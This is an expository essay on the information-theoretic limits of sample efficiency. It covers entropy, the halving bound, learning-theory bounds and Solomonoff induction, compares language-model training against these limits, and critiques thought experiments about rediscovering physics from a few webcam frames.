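# How much can be learned from limited data, and how close language models come to the limit

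## The question and the terms it needs

Sample efficiency measures how little data a learner, whether a person or a computer program, needs to reach a given level of performance. The data may be measurements, games or text. Information theory, the branch of mathematics that Claude Shannon founded in 1948 to study communication, sets a limit on sample efficiency because a given quantity of data can rule out only so many rival explanations, however clever the learner is. How close real learners come to that limit has become a practical question with large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because developers train them on enormous quantities of text.

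In principle, about 27 well-chosen yes-or-no answers can single out one theory among a hundred million, according to Yudkowsky's *Einstein's Arrogance* (2007). A current language model is trained on trillions of words and pieces of words. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a model has to learn much more than which of a hundred million theories is true, and a page of text is not a list of well-chosen answers. The question is how much of the gap these two reasons explain and how much of it is waste.

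### Guessing a number

Suppose one player picks a whole number from 1 to 16 and another has to find it by asking yes-or-no questions. Each of the sixteen possibilities is a hypothesis, a candidate theory that assigns probabilities to possible observations. For the question "Is it greater than 8?", the hypothesis "the number is 11" assigns probability 1 to yes and 0 to no. The prior is the set of probabilities the guesser gives the hypotheses before hearing any answers. A guesser who knows nothing about the other player's habits gives each number 1/16.

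Evidence changes these probabilities by Bayes's rule. The guesser multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the actual answer under that hypothesis, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. After a yes to "Is it greater than 8?", eight numbers drop to zero and the other eight rise from 1/16 to 1/8. Three more halvings leave one number. A hypothesis that starts at zero stays at zero, so if the other player has cheated and picked 17, no series of answers will lead the guesser to it.

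Sutera (2019) plays the same game with the numbers from 0 to 63 in the lecture slides *Information theory and coding*. It takes six questions, and each answer fixes one binary digit of the number. For 42, which is 101010 in binary, the answers are yes, no, yes, no, yes, no. Doubling the range adds only one question, so a few questions are enough to search a large range.

The unit of information here is the bit. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Finding one number among sixteen equally likely ones takes four bits, the base-2 logarithm of 16. Shannon credits the word "bit" to J. W. Tukey in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948).

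A badly chosen question gives less information on average. If the question is "Is it 1?", a yes gives all four bits but comes only one time in sixteen, while a no rules out only one number and gives about 0.09 bits. The average is 0.34 bits. Trying the numbers one at a time takes more than eight questions on average, while halving takes four.

Entropy is the name for this kind of average. It is the average number of bits needed to record an outcome, and so it measures how unpredictable a source is. If the possible outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

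H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …).

With two outcomes, entropy is zero when one of them is certain and highest, at one bit, when each has probability 1/2. Shannon showed that, apart from the choice of unit, no other formula meets a few modest requirements. One is that breaking a choice into stages must not change the total. For example, picking one of sixteen equally likely numbers (four bits) must equal picking a half (one bit) and then a number within that half (three bits). He added that the definition's real justification would be its implications.

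The prior matters as much as the number of hypotheses. In a tutorial on information theory, DeDeo imagines a father playing twenty questions who thinks of a car half the time, a bird a quarter of the time and a tree a quarter of the time. The best script asks about the car first and needs 1.5 questions on average, equal to the entropy. If the player with the sixteen numbers picks 7 half the time and spreads the other half evenly over the rest, the entropy falls from 4 bits to 2.95, and "Is it 7?" changes from a poor question to a perfect one. A guesser who knows about this habit needs about one question fewer on average than one who does not.

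The same case shows why statements about information refer to averages. If the answer to "Is it 7?" is no, fifteen equally likely numbers remain, and the guesser's uncertainty rises from 2.95 bits to 3.91. If the answer is yes, no uncertainty remains. The average over both cases is 1.95 bits, one bit less than at the start. A single answer can raise uncertainty or remove more than one bit of it, but no yes-or-no question can remove more than one bit on average. *That Alien Message* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes this limit in terms of halving the remaining probability.

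So far every answer has been true, but suppose the other player now gives the wrong answer one time in four. After a yes to "Is it greater than 8?", the probability of each number from 9 to 16 rises only to 3/32, and that of each number from 1 to 8 falls only to 1/32. The answer is as unpredictable as before and still takes one bit to write down, but it now provides only 0.19 bits of information about the number. This smaller quantity is the mutual information, the average number of bits that the data reveal about which hypothesis is true. Collecting four bits from this unreliable player takes at least 22 answers instead of four. A large amount of data can therefore contain little information about the thing one wants to know, and a count of raw symbols, such as the length of a text, gives only an upper limit on what can be learned from it.

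### How a language model learns

Shannon's paper also contains a near ancestor of the language model. To imitate English, he opened a book at random and copied a letter. He then opened it at another page, read until he met that letter again, and copied the letter after it. He repeated this with each new letter. The result has the letter pairs of English and little else. Using words instead of letters, he produced "attack on an English writer that the character of this", which is nearly a sentence. He stopped there because the labour became enormous.

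A language model takes in a long stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token is the unit of text that the model reads and predicts, often a word or part of one, though punctuation marks count too (Frank, 2023). The model calculates these probabilities using billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start at random values, so it produces gibberish at first.

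Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. A program feeds the model text, compares the model's probabilities with the token that comes next, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. It repeats this across books, web pages and computer code. Nobody writes down a list of hypotheses or a prior, and the program does not apply Bayes's rule. Any information the model acquires about grammar or chemistry is spread across the parameters, and it is there because it helped predict the next token.

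The score during pretraining is the loss, which is the average surprise of the next token. A token's surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. With base-2 logarithms, surprise is measured in bits, so a token given probability 1/2 has a surprise of one bit, and a token given 1/16 has a surprise of four. Researchers often use natural logarithms instead and measure in nats, where one nat is about 1.44 bits.

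Even a perfect model would not reach a loss of zero. *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning* (Jeon and Van Roy, 2024) illustrates this with an omniscient forecaster who knows exactly how the data arise but still incurs loss on whatever is random in them, just as someone who knows that a coin is fair still cannot predict how it will land. The paper therefore splits the loss into an irreducible part, which is the entropy that remains in the data once we know how they arise, and an excess that learning can remove.

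Nobody knows how much of ordinary text is predictable structure and how much is irreducible randomness. Shannon estimated that English is roughly half redundant, counting only structure within about eight letters. That would put its entropy near 2.4 bits per letter, compared with 4.75 for a random string of letters and spaces, but structure over longer stretches must lower the figure. So we can't tell from a model's loss on real text alone how much there was still to learn.

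After pretraining, the model is trained by reward, also called reinforcement learning or RL. The model attempts tasks, a grader marks the results, and the training program makes the token sequences that led to success more probable. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, roughly estimates that one attempt at a long task can run to more than a million tokens and then end in a single pass or fail. By Shannon's curve, that result carries at most one bit, and less if the model nearly always passes or fails.

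A model can also learn without changing its parameters, through in-context learning. The user puts a few worked examples into the prompt, the text to which the model responds, and the model handles a new case in the same way. A handful of examples may be enough, but the ability to learn from them comes from pretraining, and Frank reports that it appears to emerge only at very large scales of training data. Whether in-context learning is data-efficient therefore depends on whether the pretraining data are counted. One can fairly describe pretraining as supplying the prior and the prompt as supplying the evidence, but then the data that produced the prior must be counted too.

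### Two meanings of sample efficiency

Sample efficiency can mean the information a learner gains about the true theory per bit observed. In the number game, a halving question scores 1 on this measure, or 0.19 when put to the player who errs a quarter of the time. Sample efficiency can also mean the performance a learner reaches per example, which is closer to everyday use. Patel (2026) uses this second meaning in *The sample efficiency black hole* when he asks how much data a learner needs to see in a field before it can work there "fluently and competently".

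A guesser's score can be higher or lower than its share of the information would suggest. If the guesser only has to say whether the number is odd or even, one bit out of four is enough for a perfect score. If only the exact number wins, a guesser with three of the four bits still loses half the time. A learner can even have data that determine the answer and be unable to compute it. For example, if someone multiplies two secret prime numbers of a thousand digits each and publishes the product, the product contains all the information needed to identify the primes, in Shannon's sense, but no published method could recover them on existing computers.

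The measures are equal in one case. Suppose the guesser forecasts each answer before it comes. A yes has probability 1/2 at each of the four halving questions, so each answer adds one bit of surprise to the loss. After that, every forecast is certain and adds nothing. The total loss is four bits, exactly the information gained. Jeon and Van Roy prove that, in general, an ideal learner with the right prior has a total excess loss equal to the mutual information between the data and the truth. A poorer learner has a larger excess loss on the same data.

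The word "sample" is also ambiguous when data are repeated. A developer can run a model over the same text four times, and a person can replay a chess game or an awkward conversation in memory. In the discussion of the essay *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, one participant argues that a person's replays should not count as new data, because someone absorbed in a memory is mostly not attending to the senses, so the replay replaces fresh data rather than adding to it. He accepts that repeated passes are useful to an engineer with plenty of computing power and a fixed amount of text. That seems right, and it suggests counting distinct data separately from the processing done on them.

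### Three gaps

A claim that language models learn inefficiently needs a standard of comparison, and three are in circulation.

The most demanding is the unlimited learner, an ideal Bayesian reasoner with unlimited computing power. It tracks every hypothesis its prior allows, however many there are, and updates the probability of each one exactly. Jeon and Van Roy defend studying such a learner with Shannon's maxim "information first, then computation", meaning that finding out what the data permit gives practical methods a target. The gap between a language model and this learner measures how much usable information the model leaves in its data. A gap is not in itself a sign of bad engineering, since anything that runs on finite hardware will fall short, and on problems like the two primes it will miss almost all of the usable information.

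An engineer would rather know how a model compares with the best bounded learner, meaning the best learner that uses only a feasible amount of computation. The gap between them is how much a better training method could gain from the same text on computers that someone could afford. This gap is also the hardest to measure, because nobody knows what the best bounded learner is. If a new method beats the standard one on the same data, the gap was at least as large as the improvement. If no one finds a better method, there may be none to find, or the search may have missed it. The gap may also be small for one amount of computation and large for another.

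Newspapers most often compare language models with people. Frank points out that children in middle childhood quickly master new games and devices, though they have encountered only a small fraction of the language that a model reads. A person is also a bounded learner, so if the comparison is fair, a person who does better with less data shows that a better learner than the model is physically possible. But it is hard to make the comparison fair, because people have brains shaped by evolution and can see and handle the things that words refer to, and a word count includes neither advantage. A model that matched people could still have much room to improve, because evolution did not need to make the human brain the best learner that a given amount of computation allows.

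## Proofs for a learner with unlimited computing power

A learner with unlimited computing power is limited only by how much data it has, so mathematicians can prove what it can and cannot infer from a given number of observations. No other learner with the same prior does better on average, so these limits also apply to people and language models.

### The halving bound

The central result, the halving bound, is that a learner cannot expect a yes-or-no observation to remove more than half of the remaining probability. Yudkowsky stated it in *That Alien Message*, a 2008 story about a civilisation that decodes a signal from the stars. He wrote that one additional bit "cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining hypotheses", and specified that he meant half of the probability rather than half of the number of theories. He added that a redundant message conveys no more than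 its compressed version, and that a bit conveys nothing about a quantity if the two are uncorrelated across the worlds the learner considers probable.

The derivation takes a few lines. Suppose each remaining hypothesis firmly predicts either yes or no, and the ones that predict yes hold a share p of the probability. The learner then expects a yes with probability p. A yes removes the hypotheses that predicted no, which hold 1 − p. A no comes with probability 1 − p and removes p. The expected share removed is

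p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p).

This is largest at p = 1/2, where it equals one half. The expected information is the entropy of the answer, H(p), which is also largest at p = 1/2, where it equals one bit.

*Bounds on the Sample Complexity of Bayesian Learning Using Information Theory* (Haussler, Kearns and Schapire, 1994) derived both expressions for a learner who sees labelled examples, such as pictures marked "dog" or "not a dog". There, 2p(1 − p) is the chance that a learner who picks one surviving hypothesis at random, in proportion to its probability, and uses it to predict the label will be wrong. The two quantities agree because the pick is wrong exactly when the label removes it.

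Many hypotheses only make an answer more or less probable. An observation then moves probability between hypotheses without ruling any out. The limit still holds, with p as the average probability of a yes. In the number game, if the other player answers wrongly one time in four, the answer to a halving question moves only a quarter of the probability.

The word "expect" matters because a single surprising answer can eliminate almost every possibility. Suppose a learner is trying to find the rule that decides which objects belong to a category, and knows that the rule may require, forbid or ignore each of seventeen yes-or-no attributes, as in "red, made of metal and not hollow". That allows 3¹⁷ rules, or about 129 million. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) uses such rules, called Boolean conjunctions, as its worked example.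 Any given object satisfies only about one in a thousand of them. If all the rules are equally likely and the learner asks whether an object belongs, a yes eliminates 99.9% of the rules and provides about ten bits. A no is far more likely but eliminates only 0.1%. On average, the question eliminates 0.2% of the rules and provides 0.012 bits.

Large and small gains in information always add up to the same total. The study notes *Information Content* illustrate this with a game of battleship from David MacKay's textbook *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms*, in which one ship is hidden on one of 64 squares. A hit on the first shot gives six bits, while a miss gives about 0.02. A player who misses 32 times and then hits gets one bit from the misses combined and five from the hit. The total is six bits however the game goes, because finding one square among 64 takes six bits.

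Yudkowsky's caveat about redundancy follows from the meaning of entropy. A message's entropy is, to within one bit, the average length of its shortest encoding, and a message cannot carry more information about the truth than its entropy. If a reliable player gives every answer three times, the extra copies add no information. Repetition helps when a player makes independent errors, because the second copy is not fully predictable from the first.

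The qualification about correlation requires full statistical independence. Suppose a number is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, and the answer reveals whether it is 0. The answer is informative, even though it has zero correlation with the number in the statistician's usual sense. Independence must also take account of what else the learner knows. If someone encrypts a yes-or-no message by flipping it whenever a fair coin lands heads, neither the encrypted message nor the record of the coin reveals anything about the message on its own, but together they reveal it.

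### A hundred million theories

Identifying one of a hundred million equally likely hypotheses takes 26.6 bits, so the learner needs the 27 well-chosen answers mentioned earlier. Twenty answers can form only 2²⁰ different sequences, about a million, and the learner can name only one hypothesis for each. With twenty answers, it therefore has at most about a 1% chance of being right.

*Einstein's Arrogance* gets its figure of 27 bits from a slightly different calculation. Yudkowsky imagines tests that the true theory always passes and a false one passes only by chance. If a false theory has a one-in-a-million chance of passing (about 20 bits), roughly a hundred false theories survive alongside the true one. At 27 bits, the average number of false survivors falls to 0.75, and the true theory has odds of 1.34 to 1, or a probability of 57%, so Yudkowsky says that a theorist needs about 27 bits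 to give the right candidate more than half of the probability. Raising that probability above 99% takes 34 bits.

Unreliable answers quickly raise the number of answers the learner needs. If each answer is right 90% of the time, even a perfect question yields only 0.53 bits, and the learner needs at least about 50 answers to collect 26.6 bits. If each is right 60% of the time, the yield falls to 0.03 bits and the minimum rises to about 915 answers.

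All these cases follow from one formula. The mutual information between the data and the truth is

I = H(data) − H(data given the truth),

where the last term is the randomness that would remain in the data for someone who already knew the truth. That term cannot be negative, so the mutual information never exceeds the entropy of the data. Processing cannot increase it either. Jeon and Van Roy include a proof of this second fact, the data processing inequality. A summary or translation of a text can contain no more information about the truth than the text did, unless whoever makes it adds knowledge from elsewhere.

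Fano's inequality converts a shortage of information into a minimum rate of error. For N equally likely hypotheses, a simplified form that Jeon and Van Roy use in one of their proofs becomes

chance of naming the wrong hypothesis ≥ 1 − (I + 1) / log₂ N,

with I in bits. A hundred answers that are each right 60% of the time carry at most 2.9 bits in total. A learner who has to pick one theory out of a hundred million on that basis will be wrong at least 85% of the time.

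For 20 bits, the inequality guarantees only that the error rate is at least 21%, compared with 99% for twenty yes-or-no answers. The bound is lower because Fano's inequality covers every kind of data that carries 20 bits on average. An informant who gives the full answer three times out of four, and otherwise stays silent, provides about 20 bits on average and lets the learner succeed three times out of four. Twenty yes-or-no answers are too few to spell out a full answer of 27 digits. The average number of bits therefore does not by itself determine how often a learner will succeed.

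### Einstein's confidence

Yudkowsky used the 27 bits to defend a famous remark by Einstein. In 1919 Arthur Eddington led expeditions to test general relativity by observing a solar eclipse. A journalist asked Einstein what he would do if the observations did not match the theory. Einstein answered that he would feel sorry for the good Lord, because the theory was correct.

*Einstein's Arrogance* argues that Einstein had good reason to be confident in general relativity before the eclipse. To pick the theory out of the vast space of possible theories, he needed evidence roughly equal to its complexity, whether or not he was aware of using it. His reading in physics is unlikely to have supplied just enough, such as 29.5 bits for a theory that took 29.3 bits to locate, and he probably had far more.

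Readers of the essay objected that a lucky guess needs no evidence. One noted that most theorists who think they have the right theory are wrong, so Einstein could have been right by luck. Another suspected that Einstein had put his faith in differential geometry, the mathematics of curved surfaces and spaces, while dozens or hundreds of other physicists put theirs in other branches of mathematics.

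The objection is partly right. The bound limits how often a method of guessing succeeds, but it can't rule out any particular success. How much we can infer about Einstein's evidence from his success depends on how often poorly informed guesses succeed. Suppose one theorist in a thousand has conclusive evidence and each of the others has the answers to twenty yes-or-no questions, enough for a 1% chance of being right. Then about nine in ten of the theorists who turn out to be right were lucky. If the others have only ten answers, their chance drops to one in a hundred thousand, and 99% of the successful theorists had conclusive evidence. Yudkowsky's argument works if poorly informed guesses almost never succeed, which is plausible for a theory as intricate as general relativity but hard to check.

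### Learners that reach the limit

A limit is more useful if some learner can reach it. The halving algorithm, whose analysis learning theorists associate with Nick Littlestone, predicts the answer whose supporting hypotheses have more of the remaining probability. Each mistake rules out those hypotheses, and with them at least half of the remaining probability. With a hundred million equally likely hypotheses, the algorithm makes at most 26 mistakes.

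The guarantee holds even if an opponent chooses the questions, provided that the truth is among the hypotheses and the answers are reliable. But it limits only the number of mistakes, not the number of observations needed to find the truth. An opponent could ask a million questions on which all the remaining hypotheses agree, and the algorithm would answer every one correctly without learning anything about which hypothesis is true.

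Haussler and colleagues calculated that when the truth is a random draw from the prior, the best predictor makes, on average, at most half as many mistakes as the number of bits it gains. For a hundred million hypotheses, that is at most about 13 mistakes. The best predictor takes a weighted vote of all the hypotheses that fit the data. A learner that instead uses one of them, picked at random, errs at most twice as often, although finding one may take a great deal of computation.

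Jeon and Van Roy's theorem extends the accounting to hypotheses that give probabilities. The ideal learner's total excess loss equals the information it gains, which cannot exceed the entropy of the hypotheses. Its average excess loss over T observations is therefore at most that entropy divided by T. With a hundred million hypotheses, the average falls below 0.01 bits per observation after about 2,660 observations. Jeon and Van Roy interpret the result to mean that a learner can acquire each piece of information about the truth only by first making an error on a prediction that depended on it.

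When the truth consists of continuous quantities, such as the coefficients of an equation, its entropy is infinite, because writing even one of them exactly would take infinitely many digits. Jeon and Van Roy therefore count only the bits a learner needs to predict with a given accuracy, which is called the rate-distortion function. They apply this to linear regression, where each outcome is a weighted sum of known inputs plus noise and the learner has to find the weights. Suppose there are a thousand weights and the noise is as strong as the signal. Their upper bound implies that a million observations provide at most about 5 bits per weight, and ten million at most about 6.6. Ten times as much data adds less than two bits per weight, even for a learner that uses the data perfectly. So a language model that improves only slightly when its developers add a great deal of text is not necessarily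 using the text badly.

Ray Solomonoff's induction covers the widest range of hypotheses, namely every source of data that a computer program could describe. It gives each source a prior probability of about 2^(−K), where K, the source's Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of its shortest program. Each extra bit in that program halves the prior, so simple explanations start with an advantage. Yudkowsky calls this procedure, which no computer can carry out in full, the theoretical limit on what a learner can extract from observations.

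Solomonoff proved an error bound for it fourteen years after his original proposal, as *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* recounts. For a sequence of binary digits, take the difference at each step between his predictor's probability of a 1 and the true probability, and square it. The expected sum of these squares, over an infinite sequence, is at most

(ln 2 / 2) × K,

give or take a constant. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) states the bound as K ln 2, because it adds up the errors on both digits, and stresses that it holds for any computable source. For a source with a 1,000-bit program, the total is about 347. The predictor can therefore be off by 0.1 or more only about 35,000 times on average, however long the sequence runs.

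If the source involves no randomness, the argument is the same as for the halving algorithm. Every time the predictor gives the correct digit a probability of one half or less, it incurs at least one bit of surprise. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* shows that its total surprise is at most K bits. So the predictor makes at most about 1,000 mistakes on the output of a 1,000-bit program, even if that output is a trillion digits long. The bound uses complexity instead of the logarithm of the number of hypotheses because there are infinitely many hypotheses.

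### Random examples and chosen questions

Most learners do not get to ask perfect questions. A child hears whatever sentences people speak, and a spam filter gets whatever mail arrives. How many random examples does a learner need?

The usual answer is the Occam bound, which Blumer and colleagues published in 1987. Servedio presents it as part of the theory of "probably approximately correct" learning that Leslie Valiant founded in 1984. The learner draws random labelled examples and picks any hypothesis that fits them all. It does not have to identify the truth. It only has to end up, with probability at least 1 − δ, with a hypothesis that errs on at most a fraction ε of future examples from the same source. For N hypotheses, a sufficient number of examples is

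m = (1/ε) × (ln N + ln(1/δ)).

This is because a bad hypothesis, one that errs on more than 1% of cases, has a probability below 0.99 of surviving one random example and below 0.99^m of surviving m of them. There are at most a hundred million bad hypotheses, so the chance that any survives is at most a hundred million times 0.99^m. By the formula, 100 × (18.4 + 4.6), or about 2,300, random examples are enough to bring this down to 1%, whereas 27 chosen questions could have identified the truth exactly.

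Servedio's rules about objects show where the difference comes from. With seventeen attributes, the Occam bound is about 2,330 random objects. The learner starts with all 34 possible requirements (each attribute present, each attribute absent) and crosses out every one that some member of the category violates. Most random objects may give it very little information.

Suppose the learner is shown one object that belongs and can then choose its own questions. It changes one attribute of that object at a time and asks whether the altered object still belongs. If it does not, the rule depends on that attribute. Seventeen such questions, one per attribute, determine the rule. The first object supplies about ten bits, because an object was so unlikely to belong. Each question supplies one more bit, because it splits the remaining rules exactly in half. The total is about 27 bits, the base-2 logarithm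 of the 129 million possible rules.

The gap can be even wider when the hypotheses differ only in a threshold, such as the temperature at which a component fails. Suppose there are a hundred million evenly spaced candidates. Seven well-chosen tests locate the threshold to within 1% of the range, while reaching the same accuracy with 99% confidence takes about 530 tests at random temperatures. Finding the exact value takes 27 chosen tests or more than 500 million random ones, because a learner testing at random has to wait for both of the temperatures on either side of the threshold to come up.

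Random examples can also work well. If every false theory is wrong on half of all cases, independently of the others, the chance that any false theory fits 34 random examples is less than 1%. Choosing the examples does not always help. In the battleship game, no shot can rule out half of the squares, and a player who shoots in a careful order does no better than one who shoots at random without repeating squares. How well either method works depends on how often the theories disagree. Theories that rarely disagree are hard to tell apart, but for the same reason a learner who settles on the wrong one will make few mistakes.

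The Occam bound is often pessimistic because it has to cover all these situations. In the threshold example, it requires more than four times as many random tests as the learner needs. Haussler and colleagues traced practitioners' complaint that such guarantees are far too pessimistic to worst-case assumptions. Similar guarantees assume the hardest possible truth and the least helpful source of examples, and they also allow for a learner that always picks the worst hypothesis still consistent with the data. Jeon and Van Roy also object that a bound based only on the set of hypotheses gives the same number of examples whether a label depends on one feature of an input or on all of them, even though learning should take fewer examples when it depends on one.

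Haussler and colleagues replaced the worst case with an average over the prior, then showed how to recover guarantees that hold for any prior. These guarantees use the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of cases that the hypotheses can label in every possible way. Straight lines that split a plane into a yes side and a no side have a dimension of 3. There are infinitely many such lines, but they can label three suitably placed points in all eight ways and no set of four points in all sixteen. For hypotheses of dimension d, the best predictor errs on the m-th random example with probability at most d/m, provided that its prior is correct. For the lines, this probability is at most 1% on the 300th example. So even an infinite set of hypotheses can be learned from a few hundred examples, if the hypotheses differ in only a limited number of ways on any given set of cases.

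They also proved that the average information in a random example never rises as examples accumulate. Early examples separate very different theories, while later ones mostly confirm what the remaining theories already agree on. A learner that chooses its questions can avoid this decline, as happened with each of the seventeen questions about the altered object. Pretraining is closer to the random case because the model does not choose its text, although the people who wrote the text often selected what was worth recording.

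### What the prior contributes

Every number so far depends on a prior. In the simplest case, a learner who gives the truth a prior probability w needs log₂(1/w) bits to become certain of it. That is 26.6 bits if the truth is one of a hundred million equally likely possibilities, but only three bits if the learner gave it a prior probability of one in eight. A learner who needs very little data may be processing it well or may have started with a good prior, and the amount of data alone is not enough to tell which.

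The penalty for a wrong prior can be calculated. If the truth comes from one distribution and the learner assumes another, Haussler and colleagues' limit on the expected number of mistakes gains an extra term, the divergence between the two distributions. For a guesser in the number game who does not know that the other player favours 7, this term is 1.05 bits. The penalty does not keep growing with the number of observations, so it becomes negligible with enough data, but it can be decisive when there is little data.

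The halving bound applies to what the learner expects, given its own prior. Someone who knows more may expect the learner to change its mind much faster. If a teacher shows the learner of object rules only things that belong to the category, the first example removes 99.9% of the rules, as the teacher knew it would. A learner who knew the teacher's habit would expect the answer to be yes, but could learn from the choice of object instead.

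Solomonoff's prior includes every computable source, but it does not escape this dependence, because the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. The lengths in any two general-purpose languages differ by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates one language into the other. A constant of a few thousand bits is trivial over a billion observations, but it can outweigh all the evidence when there are only a hundred.

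*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) proves that a predictor can be extremely close to Solomonoff's on average and still perform very badly on a particular source. The proof changes Solomonoff's predictions only after certain sequences that are very improbable under the prior, so the changes make almost no difference when averaged over all sources. But on a source that always produces those sequences, the predictor makes every one of the changed predictions, and the total squared error can grow exponentially with the source's complexity. For a source of 20 bits, an average gap of 0.001 allows a total error on the order of a thousand. Pretraining also reduces an average loss, so a low loss is weak evidence about how well a model has learned things that are both complicated and rare in its training text.

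The proofs of success also assume that the truth is among the learner's hypotheses. Servedio defends a version of this assumption on the ground that learning needs some regularity to find. If every label were a fresh toss of a fair coin, no number of examples would help predict the next one. But the learner's hypotheses may not include the regularity that exists. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and the learner considers only the hypotheses "50%" and "90%". It will settle on 50%, the closer of the two. After a thousand tosses it will almost certainly be extremely confident in that false hypothesis, and however much more data it sees, it will keep losing an average of about 0.03 bits per toss compared with a learner that knows the true probability.

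Jeon and Van Roy call this condition misspecification and think it is normal for language models. They take the continued improvement from larger models and more training text as a sign that the process behind the text is more complex than any model fitted to it.

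## Thought experiments and attempts to rediscover physics

The proofs limit what a learner can infer from a given number of bits, but they don't show how many of the bits in an ordinary observation are relevant to the learner's question. Physics is a good subject for studying this because its laws are short and historians know which observations led people to them. The first attempts were thought experiments about an ideal reasoner, and more recent ones use language models trained only on old books and newspapers.

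### A message at one bit a second

*That Alien Message*, the story in which Yudkowsky stated the halving bound, takes place on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night the stars begin to change brightness, one star each second, each becoming exactly 256 times brighter or dimmer. The changes form a binary signal of one bit per second, which stops after 32 × 512 × 256 = 4,194,304 bits, or about seven weeks.

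People quickly find structure in the signal. The second block of 32 bits differs from the first in only seven places, and the signal approximately repeats after 16,384 bits, so the blocks seem to form rows of 512. After years of study, two theories remain. One treats the grid as a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space, and the other treats it as a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to a fixed rule. Occasionally someone shows bright students only the first 32 rows, an eighth of the data, and checks how well their theories predict the other 224. The students come up with the same two theories and never find a better one.

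Ten years later a second grid arrives. Its first 128 bits fit small movements in the five-dimensional space and look nothing like what the leading automaton theories predict. The third grid provides information about accelerations, which requires a major revision of the physics. The fourth adds little, and the fifth looks almost exactly as expected.

All of this is consistent with the halving bound. If neighbouring blocks differed in seven places out of 32 throughout, a reader who expected each block to resemble the last could record a grid in about 3.2 million bits. That is still more than 100,000 times the 27 bits needed to pick one theory out of a hundred million. 128 bits are plenty for choosing between two theories that make different predictions. But Yudkowsky invented both the message and its decipherment, so the story can only illustrate what the bound allows. Four million bits from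 a real source might contain far less information about the physics behind them.

### Three frames of a falling apple

Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used his sensory data very inefficiently. He claims that a Bayesian superintelligence watching through a webcam would think of general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple. The theory might rank below Newtonian mechanics but would still be "a hypothesis under direct consideration". The third frame matters because it shows whether the apple's speed is changing, while two frames show only how far it has moved. Yudkowsky adds that the first frame might be enough if it showed a bent blade of grass, presumably because the bend is a clue to the forces on the grass.

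The claim can mean at least three things. On the weakest reading, the superintelligence only writes down general relativity. An unlimited learner with Solomonoff's prior, which covers every computable theory, does this before it sees any frames, so the apple contributes nothing. On a stronger reading, general relativity ranks high among the theories the learner takes seriously. On the strongest, the learner believes the theory, giving it a probability above one half. Yudkowsky's wording rules out the strongest reading and suggests the middle one, but he sets no threshold for "consideration".

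The middle reading depends on the prior as well as on the frames. Suppose two theories give every possible set of frames the same probability, and one takes 100 bits more to specify. Under a prior that halves with each extra bit, the longer theory starts out 2¹⁰⁰ times less probable, and no number of frames will change that ratio. A learner that keeps track of every theory may still have the longer one "under consideration", but because of its prior rather than the frames of the apple.

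### What a webcam can record

In 2023 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long objection. He took Yudkowsky to mean that Newtonian gravity would be near the top of the list after three frames, and that general relativity would have a decently high probability after one frame of an apple and one of grass. This is somewhat stronger than what Yudkowsky wrote. titotal argued that what matters is whether the frames provide usable knowledge, since a monkey at a typewriter could also produce the equations.

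He concedes that a superintelligence could learn a lot from a few frames. A single image rules out an enormous share of the possible worlds. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, markings near its centre move further than those near its edge, some disappear on one side and new ones appear on the other, which is enough to suggest a solid object in three dimensions. A third frame makes it possible to theorize about acceleration. After that, new frames quickly become less informative, and frame 21 contains almost nothing that the first twenty did not. More pixels do not necessarily add information either, since a 400-megapixel camera in a dark room with its lens cap on records hardly more than a toy camera would.

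Yudkowsky had made the same allowance for redundant messages, and it barely weakens a claim about frame three. The more serious problem is that many theories predict the same three frames. As titotal points out, the camera could be on an accelerating spaceship. The ground could pull on everything with a constant force, some invisible property like electric charge could draw objects down, or objects could speed up unless something stops them. Three positions are not even enough to show that the acceleration is constant, since some constant acceleration will fit any three positions exactly.

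Three webcam frames of a falling apple provide almost no evidence for choosing between Newton's theory of gravity and general relativity. At thirty frames a second, an apple released at the first frame has fallen about 22 millimetres by the third. Under Newton's inverse-square law, the Earth's pull varies by about seven parts in a billion over that distance, so a webcam cannot distinguish it from a constant force. General relativity's corrections to Newton near the Earth's surface are on the order of one part in a billion, which shifts the apple by less than the width of an atom. If the camera locates the apple to within a tenth of a millimetre, the expected evidence for one theory over the other is about 10⁻¹⁴ bits. A learner would need tens of trillions of independent clips to expect one bit.

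The observations that favoured general relativity needed telescopes and could not be made with a webcam pointed at an apple. Mercury's orbit drifts by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts (titotal gives 38, close to a nineteenth-century estimate), and light that grazes the Sun bends by 1.75 arcseconds.

titotal also argues that two falling apples would count against Newtonian gravity, because they accelerate downwards together and show no sign of attracting each other. His figures contain a slip. Two apples of 0.1 kg each, half a metre apart, attract each other with a force of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons. Dividing by the mass of one apple gives an acceleration of 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ m/s², more than ten times the 2 × 10⁻¹² that he states. With no other forces acting, the apples would therefore meet after about 30 hours instead of his five days, and in ten seconds each would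 move about 1.3 nanometres instead of 0.1.

Even with the correction, the webcam could not measure the attraction between the apples. If one pixel covers a millimetre, 1.3 nanometres is about a millionth of a pixel, and titotal estimates that a gentle breeze pushes an apple with a force of 0.02 newtons, several billion times the attraction. Averaging over billions of recordings would reduce random errors but would not remove a steady bias, and two apples side by side may alter the flow of air in a way that pushes them together every time. When Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between masses in the 1790s, he used heavy lead balls, a delicate torsion balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts. Building such an apparatus is a way of asking a well-chosen question, in the sense of the last section, because it makes the result depend on the one thing the experimenter wants to know.

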